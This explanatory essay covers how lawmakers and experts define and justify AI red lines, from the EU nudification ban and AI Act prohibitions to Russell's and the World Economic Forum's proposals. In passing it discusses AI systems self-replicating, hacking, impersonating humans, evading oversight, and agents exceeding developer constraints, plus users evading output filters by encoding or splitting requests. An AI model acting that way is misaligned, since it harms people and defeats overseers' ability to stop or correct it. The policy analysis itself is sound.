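# How regulators choose and justify red lines for AI

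## What a red line on AI is

A red line on AI is an outright ban on something an AI system does or something people do with one. Governments have begun to write such bans into law, and scientists, campaigners and AI companies have proposed many more. One such ban took effect in the European Union on 2 December 2026. It covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's press release of that day, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

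The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. The ban forbids selling, supplying or using a system that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. A provider (the company that puts the system on the market) breaks the ban if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer (roughly, an organisation or professional using the system) breaks the ban only by using the system for that purpose. Generating a nude image by accident does not breach the ban, and neither does generating a cartoon. Providers may still develop the technical ability to generate and edit images.

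### Prohibition, risk reduction and balancing

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous, high-risk or unethical to permit. This explainer appears on the OECD's AI policy website but gives its authors' views, not the organisation's. The prohibitions are non-negotiable in the fairly narrow sense that someone who crosses a red line cannot defend the act by pointing to the good it did on that occasion. For example, a nudification app's popularity, profits and technical quality do not count in its favour.

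Unlike a red line, much safety law imposes a duty to reduce risk, and an activity stays lawful as long as the people carrying it out take enough precautions. The AI Act treats "high-risk" systems this way. A provider may sell such a system after documenting it and putting it through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), even though some risk remains. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) links red lines to the older treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable however well anyone manages them. For example, a state may not keep a nerve-gas arsenal even if it stores the gas carefully.

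Red lines also differ from case-by-case balancing, in which a regulator or court asks whether each deployment's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. An official who works that way might approve a facial-recognition system at an airport and refuse the same system at a school, a choice that a red line would take away. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) places the exclusion of prohibited acts before any consideration of a model's performance or usefulness.

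Lawmakers still do some balancing, but they do it once, when they write the rule. The EU legislators accepted that the nudification ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They defended it as proportionate because it protects other people's rights and is limited to realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. Applying a red line also takes judgement, because words such as "harm" and "human control" are too abstract to apply mechanically, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* acknowledges. An official enforcing the rule still has to decide whether it covers a particular act, but no longer has to weigh the act's benefits against its harms.

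### Use, behaviour, capability and outcome

*AI red lines* (World Economic Forum, 2025) divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts prohibitions by use, capability and outcome. Taken together, the two schemes allow a red line to target a use, a behaviour, a capability or an outcome. A ban on AI impersonation of humans could target any of these, and each choice would produce a different law.

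A use ban forbids people from doing something with a system. The OECD.AI explainer gives the example of a rule against directing an AI system to mimic someone's voice, appearance or writing, though the system may still be able to. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to ask her father for money breaks this rule, but the maker of the voice software does not.

A behaviour ban forbids the system itself from acting in a certain way, whoever asks. The explainer's example is a system that must never claim to be a real person or suggest that it has a physical presence. A customer-service bot that introduces itself as "Anna from the Leeds office" breaches the ban even if nobody at the company told it to lie. The meaning of "impersonation" shifts slightly between these two examples, from posing as a particular person to posing as a person at all, and anyone drafting a ban would have to choose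 between the two meanings.

A capability ban forbids any system that could perform a prohibited act, whether or not it ever does. A ban on the ability to impersonate humans would outlaw any voice model that listeners cannot tell from a human, even one that announces itself as a machine at the start of every call. Schwab and colleagues found a milder rule in the United Arab Emirates, where a guideline requires notification if a system can convincingly impersonate a human.

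An outcome ban forbids a result, such as a person signing a contract because they mistook a machine for a human. The ban applies regardless of how the system worked or what its maker intended.

Drafters can easily shift from banning a behaviour to banning a capability without noticing. Under the World Economic Forum group's example red line on self-replication, AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society appeal to governments, also classes self-replication as a behaviour, but it would prohibit developing systems "capable of" replicating without human authorisation. A model that could copy itself but reliably never did would comply with the Forum group's wording and violate the Global Call's.

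The target largely settles whom a ban binds and how early anyone can catch a breach.

| Target of the ban | Who has to comply | When a breach can first come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The person or organisation using the system | Once the misuse has begun |
| Behaviour | Mainly the developer, who has to design the behaviour out | In testing, if the behaviour appears there; otherwise in operation |
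| Capability | The developer | In testing, before release |
| Outcome | Whoever the law makes answerable for the harm | After the harm |

Courts cannot fine a model, so even a ban on an AI system's behaviour applies to a company or a person. Schwab and colleagues therefore rejected a simple division of red lines into behaviours and uses. Legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of legal persons, so almost every ban would have fallen into the same category. Bans on behaviour are also hard to verify. A test can show that a system falsely claims to be human, but a system that passes may still do so when a user tries to trick it.

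Of the 127 prohibitions in Schwab and colleagues' sample, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, and it includes guidance and unpassed bills alongside statutes. Within those limits, the count suggests that governments have mostly banned conduct they can punish afterwards, while the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities that someone would have to test for in advance.

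### Absolute and conditional bans

A ban can be absolute, with no exceptions, or conditional, applying only where certain circumstances, intentions or harms are present. Campaign language tends to be absolute. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, for example, refers to things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". By contrast, Schwab and colleagues classed 90% of the EU prohibitions they examined as conditional. The nudification ban depends on the absence of consent and, for deployers, on their purpose in using the system. Even the ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material makes allowances for police investigating crimes and for testers checking that a system complies.

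Most such conditions do not reintroduce balancing. Consent is a fact about the case, and without it, no benefit to anyone else makes the image lawful. The clause on safeguards is an exception. A general-purpose image generator is lawful if its provider has taken "reasonable and adequate" measures. Measures are adequate, according to the European Union legislators, if they match the state of the art and either prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. For these providers, the red line works much like a duty to reduce risk, while it is strictest for providers who build a system for the forbidden purpose.

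A ban can also be strictly worded without anyone monitoring compliance. Of the 39 absolute bans in the twenty jurisdictions, 27 name no way of detecting a violation, a markedly higher share than among conditional bans. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of rules that contain the bans. Absolute bans are typical of criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation. Conditional bans mostly belong to administrative regimes that already have supervisors.

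### Ex ante and ex post rules

A developer must satisfy an ex ante rule before releasing a system, while an ex post rule imposes consequences after a breach. Registration, licensing and certification are all ex ante measures. A certifying body might ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose and setting. China already has a similar requirement, according to the OECD.AI explainer. Providers of generative AI there must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. The World Economic Forum group expects governments to enforce use bans mainly ex post, as they do most limits on human conduct. It expects a mix of ex ante and ex post enforcement for behaviour bans, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible prevention would be.

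The nudification ban relies heavily on enforcement after the fact. People can complain to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office, or go to court, and fines may follow. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the law, but it illustrates that under this kind of enforcement a banned product can stay available until somebody acts against it. The European Commission began by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading.

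Punishment after the event works only if someone is still able to punish. The OECD.AI explainer therefore argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It proposes requiring proof of safety in advance, as with nuclear power, where operators must show an extremely low probability of failure before they switch a plant on. This reasoning is hard to fault for irreversible harms, but it is weaker for defamation or a deceptive phone call, where a court can compensate the victim and the developer has a reason to avoid another judgment.

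### Who draws red lines, and for whom

Legislatures can bind everyone who does business in their territory, including foreign companies, though in practice their reach varies. Schwab and colleagues write that a government outside the United States and China has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Agencies have whatever powers a statute gives them. The Commission's draft guidelines on the nudification ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, explain how the ban applies but add no new prohibition. Many public bodies also publish red lines that have no legal force. About half of the use bans in the twenty jurisdictions are in binding law, compared with only a fifth of the capability bans.

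Treaties bind the states that join them, and those states must then impose the rules on companies through their own laws. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is one such treaty. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which calls for prohibiting AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, has the support of all 193 member states but is not legally binding.

Companies also set red lines for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. OpenAI's framework, which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites as a precedent, calls for a halt to further development at a critical level of cyber-offence capability until the company has specified sufficient safeguards. A company can change such a rule because it wrote the rule itself. A developer can use contracts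 to apply its red lines to customers, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Those contracts do not stop a competitor from selling without the restrictions.

### What a proposed ban has to answer

Whoever draws the line has to say why this behaviour deserves a ban when many other harmful ones do not, where exactly the line runs, and whether anyone can comply. A proposed line can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Few people would defend an AI system that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, yet the World Economic Forum group concedes that "advising" on such weapons is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and prior knowledge. Self-replication is easier to define, but according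 to the OECD.AI explainer, developers of today's large language models, the technology behind chatbots, probably could not prove to a regulator that their systems will never cross a given line.

People disagree about what to ban because they disagree about what justifies a ban. Some, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, would ban what an ordinary person can see is unacceptable without an expert's explanation. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits practices on the grounds that they violate fundamental rights. Supporters of risk thresholds want experts to set a level of dangerous capability or expected harm above which development or release must stop unless safeguards are in place. Opponents of special bans would rather let developers release their systems and hold developers liable for the damage.

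## The case for banning what an ordinary person would find unacceptable

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, wants governments to ban a short list of AI behaviors, chosen because hardly anyone would defend them. He made the argument in an essay, *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, after the 2023 Global AI Safety Summit. According to Creative Collaboration's *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N. Here’s what they might be* (2025), the essay gives four examples of what an AI system should not do: try to copy itself, try to break into other computer systems, give instructions for making biological weapons, and produce false and harmful statements about real people.

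### Why not simply require AI to be safe

A law requiring AI systems to be safe would need to define "safe". Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that this is fairly easy for an aircraft, because it should not touch the ground unless you want it to. But a general-purpose AI system has countless uses, and its possible harms are just as varied. A chatbot may draft a will or suggest a drug dose, and a safe answer means something different in each case.

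In written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell ruled out two alternatives: banning the dangerous class of systems and making every developer follow an approved design. He argued that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would catch only the systems that threaten human survival, and that no AI design came with the reasonable guarantees of safety that a standard nuclear reactor design has. Developers were training models to prefer acceptable answers, but this reduced bad answers without eliminating them, and Russell called such methods "highly porous".

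The remaining option is to forbid particular behaviours. Russell told reporters in Hong Kong that you can't easily write down what it means for general-purpose AI to be safe, but you can list things you definitely don't want it to do (Gu, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, 2025).

Russell told the Senate that these bans are necessary for safety but not sufficient. A system that never copies itself, hacks a computer or libels anyone may still give bad medical advice. He also asked Congress for licensing of AI providers, labels on machine-generated content and a new regulatory agency.

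Bans on behaviour also go out of date slowly. David van Weel, a NATO official, warned at a London technology festival that rules based on the AI of the day would be obsolete within two years, as Taylor reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (2023). The European Union had already had to add an entire section to its draft AI Act to cover large language models, which legislators had not considered when they began. A ban on breaking into other people's computers mentions no particular technology, so it would have covered chatbots from the day they appeared.

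### Common sense as the selection rule

Russell uses common sense to decide what belongs on the list. He told Handelsblatt that self-replicating without permission, posing as a human and advising terrorists on biological weapons were obvious no-gos. Some of the incidents in his Senate evidence are unacceptable by the same test. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment case against an American law professor and a bribery conviction against an Australian mayor. In an exercise with MIT students, chatbots took an hour to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and they named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders.

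The appeal of such a rule is largely political. A ban on chatbots coaching terrorists needs very little explanation, whereas a legislator who wants to cap the computing power used to train a model has to explain what training is and why the cap should be set at a particular number. Any company that lobbies against the ban on coaching terrorists also has to say publicly why it should be allowed to keep selling its product without that restriction.

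Obvious red lines also make it easier to justify putting the burden of proof on developers. According to Gu, Russell thinks it "quite reasonable" for governments to demand evidence, before a system's release, that it will not do the things on the list. "It is for the provider to show that their systems meet these criteria," Russell wrote, and if the provider can't, "so be it". The demand would be much more contentious if the standard were fairness. Russell told the Senate that people define that word in various ways or not at all, so a developer could reasonably ask which definition to meet. But a developer who cannot give assurance about biological weapons is admitting that the product might help someone build one.

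Russell's scheme partly answers a complaint from Roeland Decorte, the founder of a health-data startup, who told Taylor that regulators will never have the expertise to know what is in an individual algorithm. The scheme requires the developer to do the explaining, although the regulator still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad explanation.

It is less certain how much public support the bans would attract. In January 2026 Russell pointed to polls showing serious concern about superintelligent systems and about AI's effects on jobs and children, according to Stellar Moments' unofficial webinar summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). But people who are worried about AI may not support a particular ban. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* attracted more than 200 prominent signatories, including people who disagree sharply about how soon highly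 capable AI will arrive. Creative Collaboration suggests, though, that the call may have held them together by leaving the lines unspecified, and describes Russell's four examples as probably the most concrete proposal from any signatory.

Self-replication appears in every list Russell gave between 2023 and 2026, but it is probably the least obvious of his examples to someone outside the field, since people copy software every day. In his Senate evidence, he called self-replication and hacking unacceptable "from the technical AI safety point of view", and defamation unacceptable from the point of view of the public's safety. An ordinary person may first need an expert to explain briefly that shutting down one copy of a system achieves little if others are running elsewhere.

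### Clear enough to test

A rule that everyone can recognise may still be too vague to test. The OECD.AI explainer *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes how to make such a rule more precise. Drafters identify behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then work through cases until the grey area in between is too small to matter.

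A ban on advice about biological weapons, for example, would clearly allow an explanation of how a vaccine works and clearly forbid a laboratory protocol for making a virus more contagious. A student's question about why some viruses spread through the air and others do not falls between the two, and the drafters would have to decide how much detail an answer may contain.

The explainer gives this work to policymakers, regulators and experts. Once they have finished, the developer has to prove that its system does not cross the line, and if it can't, it has to redesign the system. The order matters because a developer cannot fairly carry the burden of proof while the authorities are still deciding what it has to prove.

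L. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, emphasizes rules that people can remember. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), he complains that AI companies' rules are set out in long documents that few people read, which makes violations hard to spot. He argues that a short list would let citizens say "that's not allowed" and be understood. His examples are that humanity keeps ultimate authority over AI, and that AI systems must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable.

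The rule "Do not cause harm" has the problem that Russell's approach tries to avoid. An AI system that recommends surgery causes some harm to prevent more, and a tester would not know whether to record a violation. Reif accepts that ten sentences cannot replace detailed regulation and expects the details to come later. A statute could combine the two approaches by stating a short prohibition that the public can recognise and defining it in technical terms that developers can test against. The technical definition would have to stay close to what people thought they were supporting.

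Reif and Russell also disagree about what is missing. Reif writes that developers could train all five principles into a model, and already do so with most of them, so what is mainly lacking is agreement that such a minimum should exist. He concedes that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have not always stayed within their developers' constraints. Russell sees that unreliability as the main reason to have the bans.

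### Bans that a filter cannot satisfy

The cheapest way to comply with a ban on certain outputs is an output filter, a separate program that blocks any of the model's answers that look forbidden. The model itself is unchanged. A filter might catch most recipes for nerve gas, but a user could ask for the answer to be encoded or split into harmless-looking pieces. A filter would be even less effective against an AI agent that copies itself to another server, because the agent may never write anything for a user to read.

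The World Economic Forum group, which included Russell, therefore wanted red lines to be hard to comply with. The group wrote that, for a ban to raise the standard of safety engineering, compliance has to go "well beyond simple output filters". It wanted monitoring of the whole system, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability.

The title of Russell's essay refers to the same difference. Trying to make AI safe means building a system first and then suppressing its unacceptable behaviour, while making safe AI means designing the system so that the behaviour cannot arise. According to Creative Collaboration, the essay describes an important side effect of red lines, which is that developers' safety engineering would improve greatly. Russell had similarly predicted to the Senate that such rules would make developers do more research on predictable and controllable AI.

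Russell wants a ban to advance the state of the art in safeguards, but most regulation is less ambitious. The nudification ban, for example, sets the current state of the art as the standard. Like Russell, the OECD.AI explainer argues that the required level of safety should depend on what people need protection from, and that a developer's current inability to reach that level is no reason to lower it.

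In his Senate evidence, Russell listed several lines of research that might lead to AI systems that stay within red lines. Some researchers work on systems that learn what people want, while others restrict a system to forms of reasoning that they can prove sound. Another approach builds AI out of well-understood components, so that engineers can predict the system's behavior from its parts. An established field of computer science also develops mathematical proofs that programs meet their specifications, though in 2023 it had little overlap with AI research.

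The World Economic Forum group calls formal proof the "gold standard" but accepts that other methods are possible. It also wants a second layer of protection, such as a monitor that shuts the system down when it detects a violation, in case the developer's safety argument is wrong. Russell asked the Senate for a similar rule that would require providers to have a demonstrably effective way to terminate a system and all its copies, and to use it if, for example, the system began to replicate.

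The argument is at its most speculative in assuming that a strict rule would produce the missing engineering. Russell told the Senate that approaches to safety by design were less well developed than the porous methods already in use. According to Stellar Moments, he went further in 2026, suggesting that training an enormous model whose workings nobody understands may be the wrong way to build AI if people want guarantees about its behaviour. If he is right, developers would have to replace their technology, which is slower and more expensive than improving it. But a company that can sell its current models without any guarantee has little commercial reason to look for a replacement.

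### Removal from the market and a tenth of revenue

At the London festival in September 2023, Russell said that a system that crosses a red line should come off the market immediately and that its developer should pay a fine of 10% of annual revenue. "It puts the existential risk on the company," he said, according to Taylor. That risk would give a company a huge incentive to design systems that do not do what the law forbids. The proposed fine is somewhat above the 7% ceiling that large companies face under the EU's nudification ban.

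Removal is probably the heavier penalty. A 10% fine costs a company about five weeks' revenue. Withdrawing its main model cuts off most of its income until it can produce a version that complies, and nobody can say how long that would take with today's methods. In his Senate evidence two months earlier, Russell treated removal as the basic response and fines as a possible addition.

Russell told the Senate that systems that defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market", directly after describing how ChatGPT had done so. Read literally, this rule is so strict that ChatGPT would have had to come off the market in 2023 over a handful of false statements among an enormous number of answers.

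Russell seems to have allowed for some failures since then. According to Stellar Moments, he said in the 2026 webinar that impersonating a human might be tolerable once a month, whereas the acceptable chance of human extinction might be one in 100 million per year. The ban could still have no exceptions, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a system would ask how often it is likely to break the rule, and would apply a much lower limit to the worst harms.

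His emphasis has also moved from punishment to approval before release. In September 2026 he criticised a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow AI development without stopping it, much as a safety car slows a motor race. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), which drew on a Guardian report, Russell replied that a new aircraft enters service only once it has passed every test and the government has certified it, and that if this takes more than a year, so be it. Under this approach, a developer could release systems as fast as it could show that they comply.

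### Three tests and nine candidates

The World Economic Forum group turned the common-sense idea into three tests. The first is clarity, which requires the forbidden behaviour to be well defined and measurable. The second is obvious unacceptability, which means a violation should be severely harmful and clearly go against society's norms. The third is universality, which means the ban should apply consistently across contexts, places and periods.

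The group then listed nine candidate bans but did not recommend that governments adopt any. It conceded that three fall short of its own tests. In the table, "conceded" marks those shortfalls, "doubtful" marks a difficulty that the group did not raise but that its wording suggests, and a dash means the wording shows no evident problem.

| Candidate ban | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality |
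|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | – | – | – |
| Breaking into computer systems | – | – | – |
| Advising on weapons of mass destruction | Conceded | – | – |
| Direct physical attacks on humans | – | – | Doubtful: possible military exception |
| Impersonating a human | – | Doubtful: some cases are minor | – |
| Defaming real people | Conceded | – | Conceded |
| Unauthorised surveillance | Doubtful: covers "improper" monitoring | – | – |
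| Disseminating private information | – | – | Doubtful: depends on what local law requires |
| Discriminatory actions | Doubtful: covers "inappropriate" bias | – | Conceded |

The test of obvious unacceptability eliminates almost none of the nine behaviours. The group described all of them as clearly undesirable, and the only doubt is about severity, since a delivery company's chatbot that poses as a human clerk is more a nuisance than a severe harm. The other two tests account for most of the differences between the behaviours. Almost everyone condemns defamation and discrimination, but not everyone defines them the same way. Defamation law has grey areas and varies by country, and discrimination law protects different groups in different countries.

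The three tests can also conflict. A ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is perhaps the easiest red line to explain to a voter, but it falls short on clarity. Russell still used biological weapons as an example in 2025 and 2026, when defamation was no longer among the examples he gave reporters. The weapons ban is worth keeping if drafters can narrow the grey area enough, and the scale of the possible harm is a good reason to try.

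According to Gu, Russell told reporters that his behavioural red lines came out of a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western AI researchers. Their agreement is some evidence that the bans on replication, hacking and biological weapons do not depend on one country's values, although researchers are not governments.

### Popular and hard to meet

Supporters of this approach want a red line to require something that the public regards as the bare minimum but that developers do not yet know how to guarantee. An unpopular ban would probably not become law, and developers could carry on as before if a simple filter were enough to comply.

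Russell believes that no large language model can demonstrate compliance with even his four examples, according to Creative Collaboration, which concludes that strict enforcement would arguably keep every current model off the market. People who support a ban on chatbots that help terrorists may not realise this, and probably assume that most chatbots already comply or could after a modest repair. Russell is untroubled by the difficulty, pointing out that governments regulate medicines and nuclear power without asking whether compliance is easy. But voters who use chatbots at work might well object, and a government that had won their support for the ban would have to decide whether to withdraw the products, give developers more time or accept weaker proof.

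## The case for deriving bans from fundamental rights

A rival view holds that a government should ban an AI practice if it violates people's fundamental rights, even if most voters don't object. In the European Union these are mainly the rights in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as dignity, privacy, equal treatment and a fair trial. They matter most to people whom a majority might be willing to treat badly. For example, the Dutch government used a system called SyRI in poor neighbourhoods to search combined official records for people likely to be committing welfare fraud. Voters seldom object to catching welfare fraud, but a court in The Hague stopped the programme in February 2020 because the law behind it breached the right to private life.

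The EU AI Act of 2024 is the main attempt to base AI bans on fundamental rights. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act was the first law anywhere to draw red lines for AI.

### From a right to a ban

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* (December 2018) show how to get from a right to something a developer can act on. The group, a panel of 52 people appointed by the European Commission, started from human dignity, the idea that everyone has worth simply by being human. It follows that people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which requires enough information to consent to what happens to them. The group expected this approach to reduce legal uncertainty because Europeans have been applying fundamental rights for decades.

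This reasoning supports a requirement for consent, which is weaker than a ban. The Charter lets governments limit most rights if the limit has a basis in law, is necessary and proportionate, and leaves the core of the right intact. That is why police can search a house. Anyone who uses rights to justify an outright ban must therefore show either that the practice could never pass this test or that officials cannot be trusted to apply it case by case.

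European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, argued for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as using facial recognition on everyone who crosses a public square. Its letter, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), described the practice as neither necessary nor proportionate. It added that an explicit ban would stop police, other authorities and companies from abusing the wide discretion that data protection law leaves them.

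The argument about discretion is the stronger of the two. A single sympathetic case, such as a search for a kidnapped child, casts doubt on the claim that scanning a crowd is never proportionate. But a ban may protect people better than thousands of decisions by officials who each believe their own case is exceptional.

### The expert group's missing red lines

The Commission's expert group originally planned to include red lines in its guidelines. It asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reports that the two held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

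A leaked early draft contained such a list under the heading "Red Lines for the application of AI", according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. In the draft it published in December 2018, the group called the same sort of applications "critical concerns" and admitted that its members disagreed about how concerning they were. The group had also softened its wording. It still wrote in one chapter that governments should never systematically score citizens, but in the section on concerns it wrote only that large-scale scoring endangers people's freedom, especially when it is disproportionate. Where scoring is confined to one area of life, it asked for transparency and ideally an opt-out.

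The final guidelines of April 2019 discussed tensions between principles and how to document trade-offs, but did not use the phrase "red lines" or the word "non-negotiable". A few weeks earlier, Metzinger (2019) had objected in *AI at the service of society*, slides for a European Parliament event, that some situations have no ethically acceptable trade-off. This objection summarises the rights-based case for a ban, because weighing harms against benefits assumes that enough benefit could justify anything.

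Metzinger blamed industry, which held 23 of the 52 seats, while philosophers held four. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared; he declined to comment. Successive drafts show that the red lines were removed, but the evidence about who removed them comes from two members who were unhappy with the result. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, also threatened to leave if a section on the long-term risks of highly intelligent AI stayed in, so not all the group's disputes were between companies and ethicists.

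The same group soon returned to the idea of red lines. In June 2019 it recommended banning mass-scale scoring of individuals and defining red lines in dialogue with stakeholders, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation that three of the group's members founded. Metzinger had meanwhile argued that, realistically, only the next European Commission could draw convincing red lines, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

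The AI Act eventually banned two of Metzinger and Bergmann's four examples, citizen scoring and facial identification, though the second ban has exceptions. For systems that pass for human, the Act requires disclosure. It does not cover autonomous weapons because it does not apply to military uses.

### A moratorium that vanished from the White Paper

The new Commission considered a ban almost immediately after taking office in December 2019. A leaked draft of its White Paper on AI, a document that sets out options before the Commission proposes a law, suggested forbidding facial recognition in public spaces for three to five years while experts worked out how to assess its effects. *European Commission Unveils Bold European Approach to AI Regulation* (2020), by the law firm Slaughter and May, pointed out that the drafters already worried a ban might hold back the technology and preferred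 to enforce existing data protection law in full.

By 21 January 2020 the European Commission had dropped the moratorium from its draft, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. Michael Veale, a digital policy lecturer at University College London, was not surprised. In an MIT Technology Review article, he put the change down to political tactics, since the Commission's first drafts often go further than its later ones.

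The European Commission's February 2020 White Paper proposed extra requirements for high-risk AI but no category of banned AI. To count as high-risk, an application had to be in a risky sector, such as healthcare, and also be used in a risky way. A hospital's appointment system would not qualify, because a fault in it would rarely cause serious harm. Remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, would always count as high-risk. The Commission promised a "broad European debate" on whether anything could justify using it in public places.

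The White Paper acknowledged that facial recognition could affect dignity, private life, data protection, non-discrimination and freedom of assembly. Fourteen months later the Commission cited much the same rights in support of a ban. Political pressure had grown in the meantime, though the legal analysis had hardly changed. Dozens of organisations had signed EDRi's January 2021 letter, and in March the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised members of the European Parliament stronger measures against applications incompatible with fundamental rights.

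### The Commission's four bans

A draft of the law that leaked in April 2021, a week before publication, would have banned manipulating people to their detriment, indiscriminate surveillance of whole populations, and social scoring, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour and treating them worse as a result. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI & Algorithms (Part 2)* (2021), the draft classed remote biometric identification in public as high-risk but did not ban it. Civil society groups supported the principle but objected to the exceptions. EDRi's *Open letter AI and fundamental rights* (2021) complained that public authorities could still carry out the prohibited practices to protect "public security", a goal broad enough to cover almost anything.

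The official proposal of 21 April 2021 replaced the general ban on indiscriminate surveillance with a narrower ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. Police could still use it to find missing children, prevent imminent threats to life and catch suspects in serious crimes. The proposal also banned social scoring by public authorities. It banned subliminal manipulation and the exploitation of people's age or disability only where the practice caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

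The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* justifies its list of banned uses on the ground that they contravene the EU's values, "for instance by violating fundamental rights". The words "for instance" leave room for bans that rest on some other value. The Commission expected existing data protection and consumer rules to deal with kinds of manipulation of adults that the list does not ban.

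Critics quickly found practices that seemed to fit the reasoning but were missing from the list. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, objected that the proposal classed systems that sort people by political or sexual orientation as high-risk instead of banning them. The proposal also required only disclosure for emotion recognition, which is meant to infer a person's feelings from their face or voice, although ARTICLE 19 considered its scientific basis discredited.

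### Parliament's additions and the December compromise

The EU's data protection authorities made similar criticisms in a joint opinion in June 2021. They called for a general ban on recognising people in public spaces, and for bans on most emotion recognition and on using biometrics to sort people into groups, such as by ethnicity. In December 2022, the national governments, negotiating as the Council of the EU, widened the Commission's bans. They extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, and the ban on exploitation to cover people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation.

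The European Parliament went much further in June 2023, voting to ban real-time biometric identification in public without exceptions. It also voted to ban predictive policing, untargeted scraping of facial images, biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. Negotiators for Parliament and the governments compromised in December 2023. Parliament got most of its additional bans, several in narrower form, and the governments kept exceptions for live facial recognition by police.

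| Practice in the 2024 Act | Who sought the ban | Case or fear behind it | Reason in the recitals | What fell away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Commission, 2021 | Hidden steering of people's choices | Autonomy and free choice | Manipulation that causes no significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Commission, 2021; Council, 2022 | A talking toy that encourages a child to do something dangerous | Autonomy and free choice | Exploitation that causes no significant harm |
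| Social scoring | Expert group, 2019; Commission, 2021 | Citizen scoring in China | Dignity, non-discrimination, equality and justice | Little; the final ban also covers companies |
| Predicting that an individual will commit a crime | EDRi, 2021; Parliament, 2023 | Software that repeatedly marks out poor and minority communities | Presumption of innocence | Forecasts about places or groups; tools that rely only partly on profiling |
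| Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | Parliament, 2023 | Clearview AI, a company that collected billions of photographs online | Privacy and the feeling of mass surveillance | Nothing substantial |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Data protection authorities, 2021; Parliament, 2023 | Unreliable systems that judge workers and pupils | Weak science, discrimination, intrusion and unequal power | Police and border control |
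| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Data protection authorities, 2021; Parliament, 2023 | Guessing people's religion or sexual orientation from their faces | None specific to this ban | Some traits, including gender and disability |
| Real-time biometric identification by police in public | EDRi and Commission, 2021 | Constant surveillance of public places | Private life, freedom of assembly and non-discrimination | Parliament's version without exceptions |

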